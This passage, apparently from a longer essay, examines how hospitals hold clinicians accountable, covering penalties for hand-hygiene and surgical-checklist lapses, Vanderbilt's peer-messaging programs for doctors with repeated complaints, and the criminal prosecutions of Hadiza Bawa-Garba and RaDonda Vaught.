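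Hospitals reported near-complete compliance throughout. Lucian Leape argued in an accompanying editorial that the result was probably disappointing because teams had not really used the checklist. He may be right, since staff can tick a box without stopping to talk. But his explanation weakens the case for penalties. An auditor in Ontario would have found almost nobody to punish, because nearly all the forms were complete, and the threat of suspension would have given staff another reason to fill in the form whether or not they had used the checklist.

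So the full checklist did not meet the evidence condition, at least not as a province-wide requirement. The study is less informative about the time-out, the single step for which Wachter and Pronovost proposed a penalty. The time-out is mainly meant to prevent surgery on the wrong site or patient, which Urbach's team did not measure. Wachter and Pronovost estimated that there are 4,000 wrong-site operations a year in the United States, so few among tens of millions of procedures that even a large study could miss a benefit. The case for the time-out is mostly that it takes a minute and guards against a terrible mistake. Many surgeons would accept that reasoning, but it isn't strong evidence that the time-out reduces harm.

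### Dekker and Hugh's reply

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher at Lund University in Sweden, and Thomas Hugh, a doctor in Sydney, objected to the proposal in a letter to the journal (Dekker and Hugh, 2010). They cited a two-year study of a large facility, which found that penalties did not deter the unwanted behaviour. Staff hid the evidence instead, so managers learned less about what was going on. Intervention by colleagues had worked better than punishment by administrators. Dekker and Hugh also asked who would be allowed to decide which acts were blameworthy, since that depends on an observer's opinion of what the person should have foreseen, and noted that some uncertainty remained about when and how hands should be washed.

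Their point about concealment is strongest for mistakes that only the person involved knows about, such as a wrong dose that did no harm. Hand hygiene is different because an observer can see it. But staff can comply just because they are being watched, as seems to have happened in São Paulo without any penalties. The letter gave no figures and did not identify the facility, so it is hard to tell how far its findings would apply to a surgeon who skips the time-out.

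Harry Peled, a doctor in California, sent the journal a different objection. Safety organisations had pressed hospitals to keep the blood sugar of critically ill patients between 80 and 110 milligrams per decilitre, and told doctors who disagreed that they were behind on the evidence. A large trial then showed that this tight target caused more deaths than a looser one. Fines for missing the tight target would have punished doctors who were right to reject it.

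In their response, Wachter and Pronovost agreed that hospitals should penalise violations of very few practices. These should be easy to follow and supported by evidence that is likely to hold up, and other attempts to improve compliance should have failed. They thought tight glucose control was better handled through education and computer reminders. They also agreed that auditing had to improve, because colleagues don't like reporting each other, especially when penalties are involved. They suggested video surveillance, computerised triggers and secret observers. They did not directly address the evidence about concealment, and they said that expecting more of the same strategy to work was close to "magical thinking".

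Secret observation would make the measurements more accurate, but it would mean spying on staff the hospital needs to speak up. In *A qualitative study of senior hospital managers' views*, managers disagreed about penalties for repeated non-compliance. Some thought penalties were overdue, while others worried about harming the positive culture they were trying to build or pointed out that they were already short of nurses and doctors.

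### The neurologist who would not come in

In his 2012 article, Wachter returned to the argument by describing a case, with the names changed. Scott Torrence, 36, hit his head playing basketball and developed a severe headache, drowsiness and vertigo. The emergency doctor at his small rural hospital, which had no scanner, twice asked a neurologist at the regional hospital to accept him, but the neurologist refused both times. On the third day another doctor accepted him. His scan was read as normal, although it showed a subtle abnormality. That night Torrence moaned and yelled, and staff had to restrain him. The neurologist, reached at home, said an urgent problem was unlikely and that he would see the patient in the morning. By then Torrence had died of a stroke caused by a torn artery.

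Wachter saw the refusal to come in as a personal failing, and it is difficult to read the story otherwise. But it differs from the failings in his proposal with Pronovost. The neurologist misjudged how ill the patient was. Nobody had audited him, he had ignored no checklist, and Wachter does not report any earlier warnings. The six conditions would not have allowed a penalty, so a hospital that wanted to act would have needed some other standard, such as the substitution test. System faults also contributed, such as the emergency doctor having no way to appeal against a refusal. Wachter acknowledged that better systems might have helped.

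Wachter's argument about the double standard between doctors and nurses was stronger. He attributed it to most American physicians being self-employed while nurses were on the hospital payroll. The double standard was perverse for hand hygiene, since nurses in the Geneva studies complied more often than doctors. He expected Britain, where the health service employs its hospital doctors, to reach different answers.

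Doctors were also reluctant to police one another. Wachter cited a 2010 survey in which more than two-thirds of physicians agreed that they had a duty to report an impaired or incompetent colleague, but a third of those who knew of one had not done so. Leape told him that bad doctors and nurses exist and "the fact that we tolerate them is just another systems problem". This view helps reconcile the no-blame approach with individual accountability, because a hospital that never acts on repeated violations has a fault in its management. The person who most deserves scrutiny may then be the department chair who knew about the surgeon and did nothing.

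Critics worry that penalties in practice fall on those with the least power, and the people in that position seem to share the worry. Driver and colleagues, a team that included Wachter, surveyed 183 clinicians, students and patients in San Francisco about three lapses: not cleaning hands, not assessing a patient's risk of falling and skipping the time-out. Senior doctors were about as willing as patients to support a fine, suspension or dismissal after some number of lapses. Junior doctors, medical students and nurses were much less willing, with odds 83% to 91% lower than those of patients. The survey included only 20 patients and 22 senior doctors, so the precise figures mean little. In every group, more people accepted penalties than posting a clinician's lapses on a public website, which only 34% of respondents thought was ever appropriate for hand hygiene.

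### Where hospitals enforced the rule

In *Is it time to put "no blame" in the corner?* (Today's Hospitalist, 2009), Wachter said he knew of no hospital that penalised doctors for ignoring safety practices of this kind. He guessed that once a hospital suspended one physician, the problem would be over.

The University of Pittsburgh Medical Center soon came close to testing this. During an outbreak of drug-resistant *Acinetobacter*, a bacterium that is very hard to eradicate, it announced penalties for staff who ignored infection rules around the affected patients. *UPMC's fines policy on hand hygiene* (2011) set out a $1,000 fine for senior doctors, who would lose hospital privileges for a second offence or for failing to pay within a week. Trainee doctors would pay $250, go home at once and face disciplinary action. Nurses and other staff would also go home at once, without pay, so senior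 doctors were the only offenders who could keep working that day.

The penalties applied only to people who failed to comply after someone had asked them to, so the hospital did not have to estimate anyone's average compliance. By April 2011 it had issued no fines, according to Hospital Infection Control & Prevention's *"Ethical" duty to mandate HCW flu shots* (2011), and the outbreak had been declining since late January. The threat of fines may have helped, but the hospital had also posted observers who stopped and reminded people, marked the rooms with blue tape, stepped up cleaning, tested patients for hidden infection and shown staff the bacteria growing from their own hands. Outbreaks also often fade on their own, and there was no comparison group.

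Vanderbilt's program lasted much longer and produced far more data. In June 2009 its leaders made hand hygiene an institutional goal, and the results began to affect their evaluations and bonuses. Each unit supplied observers, who watched other units. From November 2010 the observers also had a brief, non-judgemental conversation with anyone they saw miss a chance to clean their hands. A committee of senior doctors and nurses wrote to the leaders of units with low scores. If a unit still did not improve, the committee involved the department chair or hospital director, and then demanded a formal plan with deadlines and consequences.

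| | Before the program (January 2007 to May 2009) | Launch (June 2009 to October 2010) | Active accountability (November 2010 to August 2012) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations per month | 105 | 1,727 | 3,665 |
| Compliance, all locations observed | 52% | 75% | 89% |
| Compliance, inpatient units | 52% | 67% | 87% |

The figures are from Talbot and colleagues. The early observers watched only inpatient units, and the outpatient clinics that joined later scored higher, so the inpatient row is a fairer comparison than the overall rise from 52% to 89%. The inpatient rise of 35 percentage points is still very large. Some of it probably happened because staff knew they were being watched. Once observers began correcting people, everyone knew who they were, and Talbot's team accepted that true compliance may have been lower. The team had not checked whether different observers would score the same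 behaviour in the same way.

Infections from catheters and ventilators fell as compliance rose, and the monthly figures were closely correlated (R² = 0.70). But two things that both improve over several years will usually correlate, and Vanderbilt was running other infection-prevention programs at the time. "I cannot tell you it's the only cause and effect," Talbot told VUMC News. Oddly, infections also fell little until compliance reached about 75%. If that pattern is real, many hospitals that raised compliance from 40% to 60% would have seen almost no reduction in infections.

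Vanderbilt's approach was quite different from what Wachter and Pronovost had proposed. Several doctors and nurses received individual interventions, but Talbot's team reported no fines or suspensions. The financial incentive was a rebate on malpractice premiums, worth at most $250 a year to a doctor who paid $10,000. Every department received the same percentage, based on the whole medical centre's performance, so leaders had a reason to care about other departments' scores. The results support Wachter's complaint that gel and posters were not enough. They also fit Dekker and Hugh's claim that colleagues are more effective than punishment, although the staff who spoke to their colleagues knew that senior management would back them. Because Vanderbilt introduced its measures in two large packages, nobody can tell which of them produced the results.

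Other hospitals have achieved similar rates through measurement and feedback. The University of Michigan's hospital began showing units their compliance on live dashboards in August 2018. CMM's *Hand Hygiene Remains a Top Priority* reported that 19 units went from the high 80s to 95% or more within a month, and that the hospital stayed at that level until the pandemic. The hospital then paused the program, and by March 2021 compliance was 86%. Infection Control Today (2021) described a surgical department with electronic monitoring where compliance was 58% while managers held fortnightly meetings about the data, 46% after the meetings stopped, and 34% during the pandemic. The department had only 72 doctors and nurses, and the pandemic disrupted much more than these programs. Even so, compliance fell in both places when managers stopped paying attention, which suggests that suspending one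 doctor would not be enough to keep it high.

Hospitals can also publish individuals' compliance by name. At a heart hospital in Qatar, trained observers secretly recorded each doctor's compliance in the coronary intensive care unit, where the rate had been 56.5% in 2014. Staff posted the results by name on the unit's board every month and gave annual recognition to doctors who reached 90%. The team reported in *Abstracts from the 5th International Conference on Prevention & Infection Control* (2019) that compliance gradually rose, but it had also encouraged other staff to remind doctors on the spot.

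None of these hospitals compared staff who faced penalties with similar staff who did not, so the effect of the suspensions Wachter and Pronovost wanted is still unknown. Some infection-control specialists have since moved away from punishment. *From Policing to Coaching* (Infection Control Today, 2026) is by a specialist who worked in the field for nearly ten years assuming that staff were out to break her profession's rules. She now thinks most people who miss a chance to clean their hands have forgotten, have something more urgent to do or work somewhere that makes it difficult, and she recommends a quiet word from a colleague.

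## Peer messages to physicians with patterns of unprofessional conduct

A staff member at Vanderbilt University Medical Center once reported asking a doctor three times to clean his hands as he entered a unit for patients with suppressed bone marrow. The doctor responded only with a look. The hospital's hand-hygiene program worked mainly on whole units, so Gerald Hickson, a paediatrician at Vanderbilt, and his colleagues built two other systems for dealing with individual doctors like this one. The Patient Advocacy Reporting System (PARS) collects complaints from patients and families, and the Co-Worker Observation Reporting System (CORS) collects reports from staff. In both, a trained colleague tells the doctor what people have said, and leaders step in if the reports continue.

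### Complaints and lawsuits

According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center, Hickson's interest began when the patient affairs office forwarded him a complaint. He told himself the patient was having a bad day, but the wording reminded him of families in Florida he had interviewed after they sued their doctors. The office had five years of complaints on file.

Hickson and his colleagues then compared complaints with legal trouble for 645 physicians in one large medical group between 1992 and 1998, publishing the results in 2002. According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's summary, 10% of the physicians drew 50% of the complaints. Surgeons with two or more lawsuits or pre-trial settlements averaged 35.1 complaints, against 6.1 for surgeons with none. The researchers also built a statistical model from each physician's specialty group, sex, workload and number of complaints. Given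 one physician with a lawsuit and one without, the model would rank the sued physician as riskier about 81% of the time.

Complaints explain only part of that figure, since surgeons and busy doctors attract more lawsuits anyway. The complaints and lawsuits also came from the same six years, so some families may have complained because they were already thinking of suing. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of bad care, as the Harvard researchers had found in New York. The study did show that complaints cluster on a few doctors, and that those doctors face more legal claims.

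### How complaints become a score

A hospital that joins PARS sends its patient complaints to Hickson's centre at Vanderbilt. Trained coders split each complaint into separate concerns, because a patient may report in a single letter that the doctor was late, rushed the examination and never passed on the test results. A proprietary formula then gives every physician a risk score, with more weight on complaints from the latest year than on those from the previous three. The physicians above the threshold are generally the highest-scoring 3% to 8% of their medical group.

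A specially trained physician, called a peer messenger, visits each physician who has a pattern of complaints and shares those complaints along with a comparison to local and national colleagues. Pichert, Hoffman and colleagues described how Sanford Health, a large and mostly rural American hospital group, introduced the system. Vanderbilt trains organisers not to assign a messenger who is the physician's competitor or friend, or who gets on badly with them. The messenger neither tells the physician what to do nor threatens a penalty. If the pattern persists after two or three rounds of visits, which Sanford held yearly, a leader takes over.

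### One surgeon, step by step

Co-worker reports lead to a conversation much sooner. *Using Coworker Observations to Promote Accountability for Disrespectful and Unsafe Behaviors* (Webb, Dmochowski and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the process with a surgeon who refuses to change his gown and gloves partway through an operation, a step the hospital had adopted to reduce infections. The first incident below comes from that paper, and the rest of the surgeon's career is hypothetical.

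A team member reminds the surgeon to change. He says it isn't necessary and carries on. A nurse files a report in the hospital's online incident system, and within two hours a risk manager checks it for anything egregious or unlawful, such as discrimination, which would go straight to investigators. This report contains nothing of that kind, so it goes to a messenger in the surgeon's department within one working day.

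The messenger has five working days to see the surgeon, preferably in the surgeon's own office, for what Vanderbilt calls a "cup of coffee" conversation. The surgeon says the research on changing gloves is inconclusive. The messenger concedes that the evidence varies from step to step, reminds him that the staff agreed to adopt all the steps, tells him that others look up to him, and asks him to reconsider. Nobody investigates whether the nurse's account was accurate. Vanderbilt's trainers think an investigation would achieve little, because witnesses often disagree and a pattern will show up in the accumulated reports anyway.

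Eight months later an anaesthetist reports the surgeon for shouting at her when she told him the patient's blood pressure was falling, and a messenger visits again. The following spring he interrupts a nurse reading out the surgical checklist and demands the scalpel. He now has three reports in three years, the threshold Vanderbilt's leaders agreed on after an anonymous poll of department chairs.

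This time the surgeon's department chair brings a folder containing the text of the reports, with the names removed, and a graph comparing the surgeon with his peers. The surgeon says that the nurses are ganging up on him and that three reports in three years is nothing. The chair points to the graph, since 85% of Vanderbilt's physicians had no reports over a three-year period. When the surgeon asks who reported him so that he can apologise, the chair advises him not to approach the reporter, who might take it as a threat.

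Under Vanderbilt's policy, a fourth report leads to a written plan that a senior dean must approve. The plan may start with a medical and psychiatric assessment, because some physicians who attracted many complaints turned out to have a serious illness or cognitive impairment. If the surgeon will not or cannot change, he faces discipline. *Retrospective analysis of factors influencing the implementation of a program*, an Australian article on introducing such a program, gives the removal of hospital privileges as an example.

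### How many physicians improved

Hickson's group has published results for physicians who had a pattern of complaints or reports about them. The Sanford figures come from Pichert and colleagues, and the CORS figures from Webb and colleagues.

| | PARS, 16 US medical centres, 2005–2009 | PARS, Sanford Health, 2011–2016 | CORS, Vanderbilt, to 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 373 | 124 | 17 |
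| Improved | 64% | 60% | 71% |
| Meaning of "improved" | Risk score at least 15% lower | Risk score substantially lower | No new report for a year |
| Others | 19% unchanged, 17% worse | 33% unimproved, 7% left | 29% had new reports |

The results are similar across very different hospitals, and 97% of the physicians in the first column received the message professionally. But none of the programs had a comparison group of similar physicians whom nobody had approached. That is a serious limitation because people selected at their worst tend to be closer to average later even without intervention, an effect called regression to the mean.

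Regression to the mean could have a large effect on the Vanderbilt figures. A physician who averages one report a year will have a year with none about 37% of the time by chance. Many of the physicians who reached three reports had been through an unusually bad spell, so their normal rate was lower. Judging by how reports were spread across Vanderbilt's physicians, and assuming that each physician's own rate stayed steady, about half of those who reached the threshold would have had a year with no reports even without a conversation. The actual figure was 12 of 17, and a result at least that high would occur about 7% of the time if each physician had a 50% chance. However, staff filed more reports over these years, which made a year with no reports less likely. The conversations may well have helped, but 17 physicians are too few to tell.

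PARS includes many more physicians but has a similar problem. Because it gives recent complaints the most weight, a physician's score falls after a bad year unless new complaints replace the old ones.

Sanford also reported saving more than $4 for every $1 it spent on PARS. Its analysts compared the cost of malpractice claims before and after the program and credited PARS with 25% of the savings. That share came from the developers' own research, and nobody measured it at Sanford. The analysts said the return would still be positive if the share were 10%, though on the same costs it would be about $1.60 for every $1 spent.

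In the Vanderbilt data, five of the 17 physicians drew new reports after the folder conversation, and under the policy each should have gone on to a written plan. Webb and colleagues recorded only two such plans and no discipline, so at least three of the five had not reached that step. Department chairs and the dean decide when to escalate, and they evidently used that discretion.

### Do rude surgeons have worse results?

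Lawsuits reflect how patients feel about their care as well as how good it was. Hickson's colleague William Cooper and others therefore turned to surgical records to find out whether a surgeon's conduct affects patients physically. *Use of Unsolicited Patient Observations to Identify Surgeons With Increased Risk* (Cooper, Guillamondegui and colleagues, 2017) examined patient complaints. According to HMP Global Learning Network's summary of the finding, *Link Shown Between Unsolicited Patient Complaints, Increased Postsurgical Complications* (2017), patients whose surgeons had many complaints may be at greater risk of complications.

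Two years later, Cooper, Spain and colleagues did the same with co-worker reports in *Association of Coworker Reports About Unprofessional Behavior by Surgeons With Surgical Complications*. For 13,653 operations by 202 surgeons at Vanderbilt and Stanford, they counted the reports about the surgeon in the three years before the operation. Patients had complications within 30 days of 10.7% of operations by surgeons with no reports, 12.6% by those with one to three, and 14.1% by those with four or more.

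Some of that gap arose because surgeons with more reports had sicker patients and longer operations. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, the complication rate was 14.3% higher for surgeons with one to three reports and 11.9% higher for those with four or more, compared with surgeons who had none. That is about one and a half extra complications per 100 operations. The result was on the edge of statistical significance (P = .05), and for the surgeons with the most reports the margin of error included no difference. The article also gives a 31.7% higher "estimated risk" for this group, but that matches the unadjusted gap between 14.1% and 10.7%.

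After adjustment, the worst-behaved surgeons did not have the worst results, although one would expect them to if bad behaviour caused complications. Deaths, repeat operations and readmissions also did not differ significantly. The researchers acknowledged that they could not account for how many operations each surgeon performed or for every aspect of case difficulty, which can lead to both complications and lost tempers.

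An experiment they cite gives better evidence that rudeness does harm. Arieh Riskin and colleagues randomly assigned neonatal teams to work through a simulated emergency with or without a rude consultant, and the teams exposed to rudeness were worse at diagnosis and treatment. This makes it plausible that an anaesthetist will tell a surgeon less after he has shouted at her. The experiment doesn't show how often rudeness harms patients, and no study has yet shown that a surgeon's complication rate falls after a peer has spoken to him. Cooper's team listed that question as future work.

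### Who gets reported

*Physician Specialty Differences in Unprofessional Behaviors Observed and Reported by Coworkers* (Cooper, Hickson and colleagues, 2024) covers 35,120 physicians in the CORS program, which by then had 193 participating hospitals and practice sites. Between 2018 and 2022, coworkers reported 9.1% of the physicians at least once, and 1.0% had a pattern of reports. The rates were higher among surgeons (13.8% and 1.9%) than among physicians who neither operate nor perform procedures (5.6% and 0.5%). The 1.0% is not comparable with the 3% who reached Vanderbilt's old threshold of three reports, because the program had by then replaced that count with a formula that weights reports by severity and date.

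Unprofessional behaviour can be common even where reports are few. In a survey of seven Australian hospitals, close to 40% of staff said that they experienced incivility or bullying from colleagues at least weekly. That survey covered all staff in another country, but the gap between its results and the low number of reports is wide enough to suggest that most incidents go unreported. Nurses submitted 70% of a sample of 120 Vanderbilt reports, according to *Co-worker unprofessional behaviour and patient safety risks*, and nurses have reason to be wary of reporting a senior surgeon.

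Surgeons who face reports sometimes say the reporters are biased. Vanderbilt's chairs had worried that some staff would file repeatedly, but the program team showed them data with no sign of this. The program's reviewers look for reports made in bad faith and had found none by 2016, but because nobody investigates the facts, they would be unlikely to spot a well-written unfair report. Messengers provide a partial check because they can withhold reports. In the first five months, they shared 59 of 70 and withheld the others for reasons such as inconsistencies, pettiness or a system fault that someone was already fixing. They could also use this discretion to protect friends.

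In Cooper's 2019 data, female surgeons were less likely than male surgeons to be reported for unprofessional conduct. Women may behave better, or colleagues may judge them differently, and the data cannot separate these explanations. The researchers recorded surgeons' sex and experience but not their ethnicity, so they could not have detected racial bias in reporting.

Webb and colleagues described two cases of retaliation against reporters, both involving physicians, and the hospital dealt with each immediately. They treated retaliation as egregious conduct, so it goes straight to someone with authority, without a friendly conversation first.

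Most of this evidence comes from the people who built the systems. Hickson is an author of all the main studies, Vanderbilt charges hospitals for PARS, and his centre funded the 2019 study of complications, though the article says the centre had no role in conducting it. The developers did publish unflattering details, including the undelivered messages and the third of Sanford physicians who did not improve. Independent evidence is still limited. *Evaluation of a culture change program to reduce unprofessional behaviours*, a study of a program in Australian hospitals, calls Vanderbilt's the most widely adopted model of its kind and notes that researchers have robustly evaluated very few large programs.

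### Accountability without punishment

In the three years to the end of 2014, 190 physicians and other senior clinicians at Vanderbilt had one or two reports, 34 reached the folder stage, two got a plan from a leader and nobody faced discipline. Nearly all of them kept their pay, privileges and privacy. They were still accountable in the sense of having to answer for their conduct, because they had to sit with a colleague and hear what someone had said about them. Wachter and Pronovost wanted a penalty once warnings had failed, whereas Vanderbilt holds several more conversations first.

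The approach also doesn't require deciding at the outset whether an act was an error, a shortcut or recklessness. Anyone can snap at a nurse once, so it relies largely on repeated reports to identify a problem. The graph then works rather like a substitution test, because the chair can use it to show a surgeon who blames the system that colleagues in the same system receive no reports. If half a department receives them, Pichert and colleagues advise looking for a fault in the team or the system instead.

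Peer message programs need enough reports to reveal a pattern. Vanderbilt installed its reporting software in 2007, held its first folder conversations under the full program in late 2013, and had trained 119 messengers by January 2015. The programs also depend on confidentiality. Hospitals design them so that state law shields the material from lawsuits, and they leave reporters' names out of the folder. Because of this confidentiality, patients choosing a surgeon cannot see what the hospital knows about him.

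Finally, leaders have to be willing to act at the last step. The PARS readiness checklist includes confronting any colleague "regardless of seniority, rank, or financial considerations". A surgeon who brings in a lot of money can ignore every earlier conversation if he knows that his chair will never go beyond the folder. The published data cannot show whether Vanderbilt's leaders would have disciplined such a surgeon, since no case had reached that stage by 2014.

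CORS covers physicians, nurses and other clinicians, so it does not cover a director who cuts a night rota. Hickson's group designed both systems for recurring conduct, and they offer little guidance on a single catastrophic mistake, such as the fatal drug error at Vanderbilt for which prosecutors later charged a nurse.

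## Criminal prosecution of clinicians

Peer messages depend on a pattern of reports, and a clinician whose single mistake kills a patient usually has no such pattern. Juries convicted two clinicians who made fatal mistakes of this kind, a junior doctor in England and the nurse at Vanderbilt, of crimes, although nobody suggested that either had meant harm.

### The death of Jack Adcock

Jack Adcock was a six-year-old with Down's syndrome and a repaired heart defect. In February 2011 his GP sent him to Leicester Royal Infirmary with vomiting, diarrhoea, shallow breathing and slightly blue lips. He had pneumonia, and the infection was putting him into septic shock, in which the organs fail. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, the most senior trainee doctor on duty in the children's assessment unit, first treated him for a stomach infection and dehydration.

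The Court of Appeal summarised what followed in *Bawa-Garba v GMC* (Burnett, Etherton and Rafferty, 2018). Jack arrived at about 10:15 am. Bawa-Garba ordered blood tests at 10:45, but a hospital computer failure delayed the results until about 4:15 pm. A chest x-ray taken at 12:01 pm showed pneumonia. She looked at it at about 3:00 and prescribed antibiotics, which the nurses gave an hour later. The blood results pointed to infection and organ failure, and the prosecution said she did not act on them properly. At the 4:30 handover she told the senior consultant about the pneumonia and one high blood reading, but said Jack was much better and "bouncing about". His heart failed at 7:45 and he died at 9:20. Experts at the trial put his risk of death on arrival at between 4% and 20.8%.

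Bawa-Garba had just returned from 14 months of maternity leave, and this was her first shift in an acute setting. She was covering the emergency department, a ward and the assessment unit without the usual help of a more junior doctor. She worked 12 or 13 hours without a break. Agency nurses were filling gaps in the rota. One of them, Isabel Amaro, turned off Jack's oxygen monitor without telling Bawa-Garba and did not mention his high temperature. The trust's own investigation found staff shortages, poor handovers, failings by nurses and consultants, and an IT fault that stopped the system from highlighting abnormal results.

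In 2012 prosecutors told Bawa-Garba that they would not charge her, but they reconsidered after the inquest and told her in December 2014 that they would prosecute. The charge was gross negligence manslaughter, which means causing a death by breaching a duty of care so badly that a jury considers it criminal. In November 2015 a jury convicted Bawa-Garba and Amaro and acquitted the ward sister. The judge gave the two convicted women suspended two-year prison sentences and said there was no evidence that either had neglected Jack out of laziness or selfishness.

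All three defendants had worked on the unit that day. The trust, its managers and its consultants were not on trial. Jurors heard about the computer failure and the agency nurses, but the prosecution and defence agreed not to show them the trust's report. The judge told the jurors that if they thought the hospital was at fault, they "must set those feelings aside". This was proper, since their task was to decide whether each defendant was guilty, but it meant that the most public examination of Jack's death largely left out the conditions on the unit.

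### Struck off and restored

The General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses British doctors, then took Bawa-Garba to a professional tribunal. The tribunal found that she had practised safely for almost four years after Jack's death, and that she was no more likely than any other competent doctor to have another such lapse. It concluded that her failings were neither deliberate nor reckless and suspended her for 12 months. The GMC thought this was too lenient and appealed. In January 2018 the High Court struck her off. The next morning the health secretary took the unusual step of publicly expressing concern about the ruling, according to the barristers' chambers 7BR (2018).

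The High Court reasoned that the jury had already heard about most of the system failures and still found her conduct "truly exceptionally bad", so the tribunal could not use the same failures to reach a milder view. In August 2018 the Court of Appeal rejected this argument and restored the suspension. Burnett and colleagues explained that the jury had judged her past conduct, while the tribunal had to decide what would protect the public in future. Gross negligence also varies in severity. The trial judge had considered the circumstances when he passed a "conspicuously light" sentence, and the tribunal was entitled to consider them too.

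This division of labour is sensible, but it took seven and a half years to reach. Nobody had challenged the finding that she was safe to work, and the case for removing her permanently was about public confidence in doctors.

### The death of Charlene Murphey

Charlene Murphey, 75, went into Vanderbilt University Medical Center on 24 December 2017 with bleeding in the brain. Two days later, while waiting for a scan, she asked for something to ease her claustrophobia. A doctor ordered Versed, a sedative, at 2:47 p.m., and a pharmacist approved the order two minutes later. The nurse who went to fetch it, RaDonda Vaught, could not find it in the automated dispensing cabinet and used an override, which allows nurses to take out drugs in an emergency before a pharmacist has checked the order. According to WBIR, a Tennessee television station, she then typed "VE" and picked the first drug on the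 list.

That drug was vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing, but leaves the patient conscious. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* puts the withdrawal at 2:59, ten minutes after the pharmacist approved the right drug. Versed is a liquid, while vecuronium comes as a powder. Vaught noticed the powder and turned the vial over to read the mixing instructions, but never read the name on the front. She injected the drug and left. Murphey's heart stopped. Staff revived her, but she was brain-dead and died after they withdrew life support.

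The hospital's systems had several gaps. Vecuronium was on its list of high-alert drugs, but the hospital had no specific precautions against taking the drug out by override, according to *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* in the patient safety trade magazine PSQH. Federal inspectors from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) reported in the *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018) that neither the high-alert policy nor the general medication policy included instructions for nurses on how to monitor patients after giving them a drug.

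The hospital's handling of the death was worse. Its spokesman later said it had identified the error at the time, according to *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan* (Nashville Medical News, 2018). Yet the death certificate gave a brain bleed as the cause, and there was no autopsy, according to a summary of the federal findings on the nursing site allnurses. The news story *Vanderbilt didn't tell medical examiner about deadly medication error, feds say* reported that the hospital had not been upfront with the county medical examiner, who should have examined the death. Inspectors did not arrive until the end of October 2018, ten months after the death, to investigate a complaint.

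CMS warned that it would end the hospital's Medicare agreement on 9 December, which would have cost the hospital a large part of its income. Within weeks the hospital rewrote its rules on monitoring and moving patients, ordered retraining for nurses and promised weekly checks of patient records for three months. CMS accepted the plan on 29 November. The threat to the hospital's funding produced these changes, since prosecutors did not charge Vaught until February 2019. The hospital never faced criminal charges.

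In March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation. State regulators had taken no action against her in 2018, but they reopened the case after the criminal charge and revoked her nursing licence in 2021.

### Error, shortcut or recklessness?

The just-culture categories depend largely on whether the person saw the risk. A doctor can commit gross negligence manslaughter under English law without seeing it, because the prosecutor has to prove only that she fell far below the expected standard, not that she realised it. The law can therefore punish a doctor for conduct that her hospital would respond to with support or coaching.

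Tennessee's law is closer to Marx. Prosecutors charged Vaught with reckless homicide, which, like Marx's reckless category, requires conscious disregard of the risk. The jury instead convicted her of the lesser offence, which applies to someone who should have seen the risk but did not. She was therefore convicted on the homicide charge without being found reckless in Marx's sense.

Assessors can also reach different answers because each case involved several acts:

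| Act | Milder reading | Harsher reading |
|---|---|---|
| Bawa-Garba saw the x-ray three hours late | Error: she was treating other children and nobody had told her it was ready | At-risk: she agreed that she should have looked sooner |
| She did not ask a consultant to examine Jack | Error: he seemed to be improving | At-risk: by 4:15 she had blood results that suggested otherwise |
| Vaught used the override | At-risk: she needed the drug and could not find it | Reckless: the patient was not in an emergency |
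| She did not read the drug's name | Error: she thought she was holding Versed | Reckless: the powder should have made her stop |
| She left the patient after the injection | At-risk: hospital policy did not tell her to stay | Reckless: the drug she meant to give can also slow breathing |

The milder readings seem more convincing for Bawa-Garba, who misjudged how ill Jack was and did not knowingly risk his life. Her failure to call the consultant is the hardest to excuse. Vaught's case is more difficult. Failing to read the label looks like a slip, because nobody would knowingly inject a paralysing drug to calm a patient. But she chose to use the override and to leave the patient, even if she did not see the danger.

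The substitution test does not settle either case. At Bawa-Garba's trial, the prosecution's evidence was that any competent junior doctor would have recognised shock, while a defence expert said the signs were subtle and incomplete. Many doctors later said they could have been in her position, but they may have been thinking of the workload rather than whether they would have missed those particular results. Vaught's peers might admit to using overrides but deny that they would ever inject a drug without reading its name, so the test's result depends on which act the assessor asks about.

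### The arguments for and against prosecution

One reason to prosecute is equality before the law. Gross negligence manslaughter applies to anyone with a duty of care, such as a gas fitter or a landlord, and an exemption for doctors would be hard to defend to a family who had lost a child. The GMC's *Independent review of gross negligence manslaughter and culpable homicide* (2019), chaired by the surgeon Leslie Hamilton, was largely a response to doctors' fears, but it accepted that nobody believes doctors should be above the law.

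Families also turn to the courts when hospitals do not answer them. One bereaved relative told Hamilton's team that trusts "bring up the drawbridge". A father said that criminal or regulatory action would have been unnecessary if the clinician and the trust had shown insight early on. These accounts suggest that early honesty would prevent some prosecutions. They also explain why a family might distrust a hospital's promise to learn from a death, particularly if the hospital had kept the cause off the public record.

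Alan Merry, a New Zealand professor cited by the review, distinguishes errors from violations of rules and argues that criminalising errors does nothing to prevent them. Robert Francis, the barrister who led the public inquiry into Mid Staffordshire, objected to the offence itself. He said a jury in a gross negligence trial has to decide whether the conduct was bad enough to be a crime, which amounts to making the law for that case, whereas a jury in a theft trial applies a definition of theft. Senior lawyers at a meeting held by the review thought the law was sound if courts and prosecutors applied it properly.

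Racial inequality may be another argument against prosecution. An analysis of press reports suggested that almost three-quarters of the British doctors accused of manslaughter over drug or anaesthetic errors between 1970 and 1999 were from ethnic minorities. Later research by the legal academic Oliver Quick cast doubt on this pattern, and there are too few cases to test it statistically.

The public is less punitive than doctors fear, but its judgments depend heavily on outcomes. In a survey for the review, 19% of respondents wanted the GMC to suspend or strike off a doctor for a one-off clinical error, and 67% did if the patient died. Marx, by contrast, advises judging the choice rather than the result. Most people said that a criminal error would involve intent or recklessness as well as serious harm. Many also thought that covering up an error suggested criminality. By that standard, Vanderbilt's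 conduct after Murphey's death needed at least as much scrutiny as Vaught's.

### Did prosecutions make clinicians less open?

Prosecutions are rare. Danielle Griffiths and Oliver Quick examined 192 healthcare cases that reached prosecutors in England and Wales between January 2007 and March 2018. Twelve led to charges, ten of them against doctors. That is about one doctor a year, out of roughly 250,000 licensed in the UK. Police investigations are more common, and even one that ends without charges can dominate a doctor's life for years.

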